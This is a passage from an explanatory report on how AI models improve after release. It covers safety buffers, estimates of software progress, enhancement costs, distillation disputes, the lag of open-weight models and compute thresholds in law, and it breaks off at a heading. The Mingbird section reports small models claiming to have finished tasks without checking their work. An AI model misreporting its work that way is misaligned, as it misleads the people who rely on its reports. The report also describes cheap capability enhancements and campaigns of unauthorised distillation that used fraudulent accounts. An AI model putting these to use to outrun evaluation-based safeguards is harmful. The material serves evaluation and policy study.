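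AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", the token budgets at which more compute no longer lets a model solve new tasks. Irregular suggests looking at cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost first falls as the budget grows, then rises when the extra tokens go mostly to hopeless attempts. The most economical budget is the one where cost per success is lowest. However, an attacker who needs only one success might pay much more, so that budget is a poor place to stop when a single success could do great harm. METR (2026) proposes making the budget part of the result by measuring an "expenditure horizon", the amount of money at which human work and AI work produce equal progress.

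Large buffers can lead a developer to reject many models that would never become dangerous. In the example above, a developer that assumed tenfold gains for three years would reject every model that had any success on the test. To avoid this, METR's protocol recommends using cautious thresholds as an early warning. The usual first response would be to pause for better tests, rather than to adopt expensive protection against a risk that may not exist.

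A buffer matters much less when a model is far from the threshold. An Anthropic employee who worked on the 2024 policy wrote in a reply to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that models had been significantly under-elicited, but were far enough from the thresholds that they were unlikely to cross them even with better methods. This defence is reasonable for a weak model but becomes less useful as models improve. In 2024, METR considered catastrophic harm unlikely from models with a time horizon below one hour, even after a fourfold increase in scale. The best models' time horizons are now well past one hour on AISI's cyber tasks.

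A developer could instead monitor a model after release and respond when someone finds a better way to use it. If people can reach the model only through the developer's servers, the developer can see how they actually use it, retest it when a new technique appears, and restrict access. The buffer then has to cover only the time until the next test, plus any delay in noticing a problem. Monitoring offers much less protection once the weights are public or stolen, because anyone who has them can run the model privately and the developer can't withdraw access. For published weights, the developer has to rely mostly on worst-case fine-tuning and a buffer that covers several years, and the evidence for setting that buffer is weakest over such long periods.

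## Statistical estimates of how much progress comes from each source

The size of a safety buffer depends on how much new methods can improve an existing model each year, and nobody has tracked that directly over a long period. Researchers have instead estimated software progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Software progress includes better algorithms and data at every stage of training, so post-training enhancements account for only part of it, and it is hard to tell how much.

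### Two ways to measure software progress

Researchers can estimate a model's training compute and measure its benchmark scores, but they can't directly observe the quality of its software, so they infer it from the part of the scores that compute doesn't explain. If a new model matches an old one's scores using a tenth of the training compute, they credit the tenfold difference to software. This method also credits software with any gains from other sources, such as longer reasoning before each answer.

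One method is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once, as Ho and colleagues did in 2024 with 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, which is a drop by a factor of roughly 3 a year, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which has the same lead author, applies the method to newer models. It first places 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks, and then relates capability to compute:

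capability = k·ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of a model's software. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models. All the models in a generation have the same algorithms and data, so differences in capability within it should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of

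e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 a year.

The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4, while the Llama 3.1 models alone give a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 is so different.

The other method makes fewer assumptions. Researchers choose a level of capability, find each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and draw a line through those models over time. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that level. Aaron Scher used this method on models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, an AI safety organisation. The median fall across capability levels was 16× a year, and a weighted average was about 60×.

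Each line rests on only a few models, so some slopes are implausibly steep. At one capability level, the estimated gain was 30,000× a year. Epoch AI describes a more extreme case, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million×, a year.

### The yearly rates

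Whitfill, Snodin and Becker published another statistical estimate in 2025. In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed all these studies for Epoch AI and gave a personal best guess for software progress across all of training.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in compute | Range | Post-training included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Statistical model | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | None |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical model | 6× | 2× to 50× | Some |
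| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Statistical model | 3× | 2× to 40× | Some |
| MIRI | Least compute for a fixed capability | 16× (median) | 2× to 200×, around an overall guess of 20× | Gains in scores, but mostly not the compute |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess (2026) | Judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× | All, in principle |

The benchmark scores reflect post-training, but the compute figures mostly don't, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use after pretraining. If a model used as much compute for reasoning training as for pretraining, and the data include only the pretraining compute, its software looks twice as efficient as it was. Some of the studies are also hard to classify. Ho describes the estimate by Whitfill and colleagues as mostly about pretraining, while *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists it as 3.5× a year for the whole of training.

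Ho argues that several different approaches are unlikely to all show fast progress by coincidence. That is reasonable, but the estimates are less independent than they appear in the table. Ho was the lead author of two of the studies and made the best guess, and Scher used Epoch's compute figures.

The statistical models can also share a bias. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time, but some have better algorithms and data than others. If those developers also use more (or less) compute, the model can overestimate the effect of compute and underestimate that of software, or the reverse. Whitfill has argued that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

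OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with the same training compute. Using the scores of other GPT models, Epoch calculates from this simple comparison that progress was 2× to 5× a year, near the lower end of the range of estimates. Progress of several times a year is therefore plausible, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise figure.

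### Software's share of the total

Researchers often combine these rates with the growth of training compute to work out how much each contributes to progress. The two multiply to give effective compute, so their shares have to be calculated with logarithms:

software's share = ln(s) / (ln(s) + ln(c))

where s is the yearly gain from software and c is the yearly growth in training compute. Training compute has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010, according to figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. With c = 5 and software progress of 3× a year, software's share is 1.10 / (1.10 + 1.61), or 41%. At 10× a year it is 2.30 / (2.30 + 1.61), or 59%. Ho's full range of 2× to 50× gives shares from 30% to 71%, so the data can't settle whether software or compute has contributed more.

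Tadepalli cites a similar figure from Whitfill and colleagues, who attribute 46% of the growth in METR's time horizon to better algorithms.

None of these shares measures post-training. The 41% comes from a rate for pretraining alone, and the 59% comes from a guess that covers everything. Dividing the guessed rate by the pretraining rate (10/3) would leave about 3.3× a year for post-training, or about 31% of all progress, but that result depends on the guess. The 3.3× happens to be close to Anthropic's informal figure of 3×.

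The division isn't valid, because the two rates cover different periods and measure different things. The 3× is based on how well models up to 2023 predicted text, while the 10× covers newer models and broader capabilities. The result is also extremely uncertain. The same division gives 17× at the high end of Ho's range and 0.7× at the low end, which would mean post-training made models worse each year.

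The formula also has no term for inference compute. If a new model scores higher because it writes 20 times as much before answering, the gain counts as software progress. So does the gain from a better scaffold if evaluators used it only for the new model. But these studies mostly compare new models with older ones, and don't retest an old model as scaffolds and prompts improve. Even a perfect estimate of software progress would therefore not show how fast an existing model improves, which is the rate needed to set a safety buffer.

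### Gains that grow with scale

The rate of 3× a year implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the inventions responsible, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than 2×. All the improvements they tested, including the Transformer itself, together gave a gain of 7.9× over an LSTM, the older design. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7×, so the improvements overlapped. Even with published estimates for other inventions added, the total stayed below 100×.

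Most of the missing gain seems to come from improvements whose benefit grows with training compute. In the comparison of LSTMs and Transformers described earlier, which used models with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, the reducible part of the Transformer's prediction error fell in proportion to C^(−0.093), where C is training compute, while the LSTM's fell in proportion to C^(−0.067). With these exponents, every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the saving from switching to a Transformer by

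10^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ 1.9.

The other scale-dependent improvement was a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and data. Influential advice from 2020 was to make models much larger while adding relatively little data. Research in 2022, known as Chinchilla after the model it introduced, found that the two should grow equally. The gain from this correction is small for small models but grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated it from published formulas, assuming that developers had followed the advice of the time, though this is uncertain for many models.

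At the 2023 scale of about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the estimated gains are 352× from the move to Transformers (when trained according to the 2020 advice), 3.7× from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6× from everything else. These multiply to about 3,360×, and the first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The 2.6× gain from other improvements took eleven years, which is only about 9% a year.

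The 88% depends on a very long extrapolation, because the 2023 figure is for about 100,000 times the compute used for the largest LSTM in the experiments. Fairly small changes in the slopes move the total from hundreds to tens of thousands. The two large improvements still made up most of the gain in every variation Gundlach and colleagues tried, so that conclusion is more reliable than the exact percentage. But researchers have studied LSTM scaling much less than Transformer scaling, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

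Josephson reached a similar conclusion from a literature review and small experiments, estimating that inventions that need large scale account for perhaps 99% of historical gains. For example, multi-query attention, which saves memory, offered little benefit to the small models researchers tested it on in 2019, but became important when models grew large enough to run short of memory.

Scale dependence makes it ambiguous how to divide progress between software and compute. In the earlier series of ever larger Transformers, the algorithms appear to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, even though only the compute changes. This part of the gain requires both the Transformer and the added compute, so it can't be correctly assigned to either one alone.

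The same may be true of post-training. Epoch AI suggests that RLHF and reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, but became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test this because their study covers pretraining methods up to 2023.

### The case for better data

Scale can't explain everything either. Ho points out that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data accounts for much of software progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10× a year would make the newer model about a million times more efficient. Their data look different enough to explain a gain that large, though their algorithms don't. Developers have moved from lightly filtered web pages to carefully processed text, much of it written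 by other models and aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data-related costs, including environments for reinforcement learning.

This spending is good evidence that data matters, but it doesn't show how much. The few direct comparisons suggest moderate gains. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large study of pretraining data in which most older web datasets differed in efficiency by at most a factor of 3, while the study's own filtered dataset was about 10 times as efficient. Their total of 3,360× excludes data improvements, which could account for some of the remaining gap to 22,000×.

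Steven Byrnes estimates a similar effect in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), using nanochat, a small open model. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests that the fall might break down as follows:

| Source | Possible gain over seven years |
|---|---|
| Better data | 8× |
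| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5× |

The three factors other than hardware prices multiply to 100×, or about 1.9× a year, and data accounts for 45% of that on a log scale. Byrnes chose these numbers to show that a modest role for algorithms is consistent with the total, and didn't measure them separately.

An exchange in the comments shows how hard it is to separate the effects of algorithms and data. A commenter pointed out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, used about a tenth as much compute as two public model families from 2023 to reach the same score on a common-sense benchmark, and took this as evidence of better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher had also been trained on about 20 times as much text from books. Nobody had trained the same model on both sets of data, so either explanation could be right.

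Better data probably explains the recent rates more easily than it explains the older 3× rate. The 2024 study measured text prediction, and Byrnes thinks better training data helps much less with text prediction than with answering benchmark questions. Developers can also use the same data at different stages of training, so the gain from the same examples of agent tasks may count as pretraining progress at one laboratory and as a post-training enhancement at another.

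### Faster progress since 2024

If post-training had become a much larger source of progress, overall progress might have sped up when developers adopted reasoning training. According to Epoch AI, the best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the benchmark-combining method described above, rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch notes that this speedup roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

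The timing doesn't fit perfectly, since OpenAI released o1 five months after the break. The break itself is also uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds a 1.95-fold increase in pace at the same date, just below its threshold of 2 for detecting an acceleration. On average, the method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none. Scores from before 2023 are especially unreliable. A few models therefore determine the date of the break, and it could easily be several months off.

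On the study's original scale, the scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models rose by about 0.15 a year from GPT-4 (1.60 in March 2023) to GPT-4o (1.77 in May 2024), then by about 0.4 a year from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 (2.09 in February 2025). Reasoning training can't fully explain this acceleration, since none of these are reasoning models. But o1 scored 2.28 at its high setting, well above GPT-4.5, and every later model that set a record in these data was a reasoning model. This comparison uses only a few models from one company, and GPT-4.5 also had more training compute.

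A single gain from reasoning training would have sped up progress only temporarily. With the average k from the Llama models, the roughly tenfold gain estimated for early reasoning models equals 0.168 × ln(10), or 0.39 units of capability. Progress was 0.34 units a year faster after the break, so one such gain would account for a little over a year of the extra progress.

The most capable model scored in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is GPT-5, released in August 2025, about 16 months after the break. Over that time, the faster pace adds about 0.45 units to what the old pace would have delivered, so one tenfold gain could account for most of the extra progress. Sustaining the faster pace beyond then would take further gains, which could come from better reinforcement learning, better data or more compute.

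Early reasoning training therefore probably contributed to the acceleration, but the ECI trend can't show that it started or sustained the acceleration. The benchmarks behind the index also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, where this training helps most, so progress on other kinds of work may have sped up less.

### What should count as efficiency

Researchers disagree partly about what these rates should include. Byrnes argues that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer and good settings for it, have improved training efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. Byrnes counts data, hardware use and the ability to handle long texts separately, and describes RLHF and reasoning training as important but not really measurable as efficiency.

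A commenter objected that these kinds of training can be measured, because a small model with them can match a larger one without them. That is the idea behind the CEG, so the objection seems right, although the result depends on the task. The discussion also included a long list of newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including the optimiser Muon, which may double efficiency by itself. A member of Gundlach's team replied that these techniques came after the period the team had studied. The 30% figure is therefore best treated as a rough estimate for one category of software. Byrnes also claims no expertise in training language models.

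Byrnes also warns against counting the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it uses falls from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then raise it back to 60%. The company might describe this as a 1.5-fold improvement in software, but an outsider's estimate of its compute growth already includes the recovered capacity. Byrnes suspects that such double counting contributed to the guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

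Distillation raises a different problem. A small model that learns from a larger one needs much less compute of its own, but the usual figures leave out the compute that went into the larger model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its main estimate for this reason. Scher's estimate for MIRI includes them because it measures how little compute developers need to match an existing capability, and those developers can often learn from the leader's model. The higher rate is more relevant to how quickly a capability spreads, but it doesn't show how quickly the best models would improve with a fixed amount of compute.

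Training for benchmarks can inflate any estimate of progress that uses them. If developers train new models on tasks like those in popular tests, the compute needed to reach a given score falls faster than the compute needed to do equally good work on other tasks. Ho expects the true rate of progress to be only slightly lower than estimated, because models apply some of what they learn to other tasks, but acknowledges having no precise way to measure the difference.

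### Data that would separate the sources

Developers already have the most useful missing figures. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks them to publish their spending on data and the training compute of models released since 2024, including how much went to post-training. It also calls for measurements of efficiency at several scales. Tadepalli finds that in a model of whether AI could accelerate its own development without more compute or researchers, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

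Developers usually change data, algorithms and post-training together between models, so better records alone would not separate their effects. Researchers could separate them with a controlled experiment, training models with all eight combinations of 2023 and current algorithms, pretraining data and post-training methods, at three or more scales. They would need to give every model the same inference budget and test it on new tasks. The results would show how much each source adds by itself, how much depends on combining them, and how the gains change with scale.

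A simpler measurement would be more useful for setting a safety buffer. Evaluators could retest the same few models every year, starting from the same original weights and using the best fine-tuning, scaffolds and prompts then available. The yearly rise in scores would directly measure how much people can still improve a model after its release.

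## What enhancements cost and who can apply them

Cost partly determines whether people improve a model after its release. Most enhancements in the 2023 survey needed less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, but who can afford them depends on the dollar amount. Davidson and colleagues put the compute cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000.

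### The four parts of the bill

Enhancing a model can require spending on training compute, data, labour and inference. Suppose a small team wants to teach an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, to reason at length. The s1 project at Stanford and the University of Washington did this in early 2025 with a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the training run took 26 minutes on sixteen H100 chips, or about seven GPU-hours. The table uses an illustrative rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, and its other prices and quantities are also illustrative.

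| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 7 GPU-hours | $21 |
| Trial runs | 50 runs of the same length | about $1,000 |
| Data | A stronger model's solutions to 59,000 problems, at 5,000 tokens each and $2 per million tokens | about $600 |
| Labour | Two people for a month, at $10,000 each | $20,000 |
| Inference | A million answers of 6,000 tokens each, at $0.50 per million tokens | $3,000 |

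The final run is about a thousandth of the cost of producing this model, yet the prices people quote for cheap models often cover only that run, not the pretraining that someone else paid for. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter model. Pretraining it on H100s at 40% of their peak speed would take about 2.4 million GPU-hours and cost roughly $7 million.

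Low-rank updates make fine-tuning possible on less hardware. A layer of the model multiplies its input by a large matrix of weights, W. The low-rank method freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA instead. If W is 5,000 by 5,000, it holds 25 million weights. With a rank of 16, B and A together hold 160,000, or 0.6% as many.

Low-rank updates mainly save memory. Ordinary fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model needs roughly 500 GB for the weights and the data stored about each one during training. With low-rank updates, one or two chips may be enough, because the frozen weights take only about 64 GB. The amount of compute falls much less, because the chips still have to run the whole model on every example. A run like s1's might still cost $15 to $20, but it could take several hours on one or two chips instead of 26 minutes on sixteen.

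### Cheap reasoning models

Three projects showed in early 2025 how cheaply a small model could be trained to reason. Each collected written reasoning from a stronger model and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate it. The scores are for the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems.

| Model | Source of the reasoning | Examples | Final run | Starting model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
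| Sky-T1 (Berkeley) | QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model | 17,000 | under $450 | 16.7% | 43.3% |
| s1 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | about $20 | 26.7% | 56.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (DeepSeek) | DeepSeek-R1 | about 800,000 | not published | not published | 72.6% |

*s1* (2025) started with 59,000 questions and kept only 1,000. It first removed faulty questions, about an eighth of the total, then chose hard and varied ones, using the length of a stronger model's reasoning as a sign of difficulty. This selection made most of the training compute unnecessary but required more work on the data.

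Sky-T1 and s1 started from the same model, but the two teams' scores for that model differed by ten points, or three problems. The gains of eight and nine problems are larger than this difference, but their exact sizes are uncertain. Some of s1's gain also came from a technique applied during use, in which the software could add the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop reasoning, to make it continue. Without this, s1 scored 50.0%.

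The improvement was also uneven. s1 beat OpenAI's o1-preview on AIME, 56.7% to 44.6%, but trailed it on GPQA Diamond's science questions, 59.6% to 73.3%. Someone who saw only the mathematics result might wrongly conclude that a $20 training run had produced a model as good as a leading laboratory's.

The recipe is easy to apply to other subjects. *m1* (2025) used s1's training settings for medical questions, without reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model took minutes on eight H100s, and a 32-billion-parameter model took a few hours on sixteen. At $3 per GPU-hour, three hours on sixteen GPUs would cost $144.

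### A scaffold for models on a laptop

*Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a free scaffold that improves the performance of models small enough to run on a personal computer, without any training. Such models often stop before they have produced the files a task requires, or report success without checking. The scaffold checks the working folder itself. If a file is missing or a test fails, it rejects the model's claim to have finished and prompts it with the next step.

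Wang and Huang ran four open models in Mingbird and three other scaffolds on 18 tasks, such as cleaning data, fixing bugs and writing reports. A program scored the resulting files from 0 to 1.

| Scaffold | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 12 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mingbird | 0.821 | 0.876 | 0.906 | 0.941 |
| Goose | 0.271 | 0.801 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| OpenCode | 0.017 | 0.465 | 0.539 | 0.896 |
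| agent-mini | 0.247 | 0.706 | 0.576 | 0.092 |

The gap is largest for the smallest model, which mostly failed by stopping early. In the three other scaffolds, 53 of its 54 attempts ended within two minutes, although the limit was at least 90 minutes. As in the coding experiments described earlier, much of the difference is probably due to a poor fit between model and scaffold. Wang and Huang note that the other scaffolds suit large cloud models and Unix-style systems, whereas this test used small models on Windows. Mingbird's lead over Goose with the 4-billion-parameter model could be due to chance.

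A separate experiment traced part of Mingbird's advantage to the completion checks its software runs. On 18 new tasks, with three runs each, switching off five of the six checks lowered the smallest model's score from 0.861 to 0.710. Telling the model in the prompt to check its own work didn't significantly narrow the gap between Mingbird and the other scaffolds.

The overall comparison is less certain because Wang and Huang wrote the tasks themselves, tuned one of Mingbird's rules on one of those tasks, and ran each combination once. The ranking held on the 18 new tasks, where Mingbird scored 0.845 and Goose 0.327. But a later version of Mingbird did worse than the original on nine of the old tasks. With the smallest model, it scored 0.788, compared with 0.914 for the original.

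Mingbird's advantage was smaller on τ²-bench, an independent test of customer service agents. In the harder two of its three subject areas, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 75.6% of tasks with Mingbird, 69.5% with the benchmark's own simple agent and 56.1% with OpenCode. Only the lead over OpenCode was statistically significant. Wang and Huang didn't test a leading closed model on their tasks, so their results don't show how close a laptop model comes to one.

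### What distillation passes on

The cheap reasoning models of 2025 all relied on distillation. The developer sends many prompts to a stronger model (the teacher), discards the bad answers, and fine-tunes a weaker model (the student) to reproduce the rest. A developer with the teacher's weights can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token, because these probabilities carry more information than the text alone.

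Distillation takes little compute because the teacher model has already found the solutions. In reinforcement learning, a weak model may need many attempts before it succeeds once, and each failed attempt uses compute. DeepSeek compared the two methods on the same 32-billion-parameter base model. The model scored 47.0% on AIME after large-scale reinforcement learning and 72.6% after distillation from R1, which scored 79.8%.

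The student came close to its teacher's performance but didn't surpass it, as is usual with distillation. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was economical and effective, but that progress beyond the current frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A student can surpass its teacher if the developer keeps only the teacher's correct answers, combines several teachers, or continues with reinforcement learning once the student has caught up. Distillation can therefore be one step towards a new leading model, but someone still has to develop the capabilities that existing models lack.

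### Claims of unauthorised distillation

Laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over companies that use a rival's model as the teacher without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect model outputs.

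The reported numbers then grew. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) covers a June accusation against operators linked to Alibaba. By September, Anthropic had named seven Chinese laboratories and described a single Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges that sought Claude's step-by-step reasoning (ClawBeat, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Other methods included secretly passing customers' requests to Claude and buying transcripts from resellers. Martindale considers purchased conversations harder to stop than direct attacks (*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026).

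US agencies also accused six Chinese companies of model distillation that month, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models.

Few of the accused companies have answered in detail. TechInformed reported that none of the three labs named in February had responded publicly when it published its article. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when China's Global Times covered the June claim in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In that article, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusations were meant to hold back China's progress.

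Tian is right that the technique is common, but that doesn't address the alleged fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute, and its figures don't measure how much any rival gained. Sixteen million exchanges is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1, so the volume was probably large enough to matter. But an exchange isn't necessarily a useful training example, and these companies also do their own research.

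A comparison with a company that avoided distillation would help show how much distillation speeds up progress. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. This suggests that ByteDance expected distillation to help, but nobody has published an estimate of how much the ban delayed it.

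### Wider access and a moving frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why smaller developers may not catch up, even if copying is this cheap. In its model, hardware prices determine how much computation a dollar buys, and algorithms determine how much performance that computation gives. When either improves, the access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect also raises what each developer, including the richest, can achieve with the same budget.

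The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. But a developer who could afford $1,000 in 2017 could train a much better model for the same amount in 2021.

Suppose performance is 10·log₁₀(budget × efficiency). With an efficiency of 1, a developer with a $1 million budget scores 60 points and one with a $100 million budget scores 80. If efficiency rises tenfold for both, they score 70 and 90. The smaller developer has made up half the distance to the larger one's old score, but it still trails by 20 points.

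Pilz and colleagues expect leading developers to pull further ahead if they increase their budgets faster than others or keep their best methods secret. But smaller developers can catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Handwritten digit recognition passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can no longer improve it much. Published model weights also let others skip pretraining, as s1 did.

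The model leads to a prediction about timing. If a leader uses R times as much compute as a follower, and software progress is g× a year, the follower should reach the leader's old level after

lag = ln(R) / ln(g) years.

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scored 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, close to the 150.0 of GPT-5 from August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much training compute. By a rough calculation, software progress would take about 27 months to make up for that difference at 3× a year, or about 13 months at 10× a year, but Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5.

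One explanation is that followers gain from copying published methods and learning from the leader's outputs, as well as from general efficiency. The compute figures may also be wrong, and Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative. If GPT-5 took only a third of the estimated compute, progress of 10× a year would imply a lag of seven months, which is close to the actual lag. The performance effect is easier to see, because OpenAI had already released GPT-5.2, which scored 153.7, by the time Kimi K2.5 came out.

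### How far behind open-weight models are

Several groups have measured the lag directly. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was level with a closed model from 93 days earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead uses METR's data on the length of tasks that agents can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies Epoch's index to cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compares benchmarks that have public questions with ones that have private questions.

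| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

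The last two rows suggest that some open-weight models match frontier models on a benchmark without matching them in the wider ability it is meant to measure. Developers can train on public questions, or on similar ones, more easily than on private ones. The public and private sets may also cover different skills, so contamination may not explain all of the extra four months. These estimates also leave out models that laboratories use internally but haven't released, so the lag behind the true frontier is longer.

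The lag is neither clearly growing nor clearly shrinking. Epoch AI earlier estimated the average lag at three months instead of four, and Raschka's figures for major releases since 2024 range from 64 to 175 days with no obvious trend. Access has widened while the leaders have stayed ahead, as Pilz and colleagues predicted, but their lead is only a few months.

### What remains expensive

Most people who can afford to fine-tune a model cannot afford large-scale reinforcement learning. The later training of Composer 2.5, for example, took about 5.7 times as much compute as the pretraining of Kimi K2.5. Based on Epoch's estimate for Kimi, that is roughly 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, it would cost around $70 million, over three million times as much as s1's final run.

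Data may be harder to obtain than compute. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data, so outsiders can modify these models but can't reproduce them. Closed laboratories also have many users whose reactions they can learn from. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning on this feedback could move them ahead of open models. The article predicts that open models will spread mainly in repetitive automation, where a model only has to be good enough.

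Running the best open-weight models isn't cheap either. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a leading model can run on only a few chips, but that is still more than most individuals own. The weights of the largest open models take up about 1 TB, and an H100 holds 80 GB, so storing them at full size takes at least 13 H100s. Renting those at $3 an hour each would cost about $28,000 a month. That is a serious expense for a small company that needs the model all the time, but one day would cost less than $1,000.

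## How compute thresholds in law count later modifications

Pretraining a leading model takes far more compute than most later improvements to it. Laws on advanced AI are mostly based on total training compute, and place duties on a developer when that total passes a fixed number of operations. An improvement that uses little compute can therefore make a model much more capable while barely moving it closer to the threshold.

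### Why regulators count training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain why the European Union chose compute for its thresholds. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number, and developers plan it before the main run, so they can tell whether they will pass a threshold before the model exists. They can estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by running time, peak speed and the share of that speed achieved, or by counting six operations per parameter per training token. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%.

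The Commission also calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability, and a fixed threshold works less well over time for two reasons. With software progress of 3× a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year. Barnett, who considers an international ban on training above a set level, concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the level. Eventually, developers could train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. Growing budgets also push more models over the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

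Improvements after pretraining add to the first problem. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP needs a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 3.3 to match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and no such improvements on a given task. Early reasoning training gave a CEG about three times as large on mathematics and science, and used little extra training compute. Prompts, scaffolds and longer reasoning add nothing to training compute.

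### The EU's one-third rule

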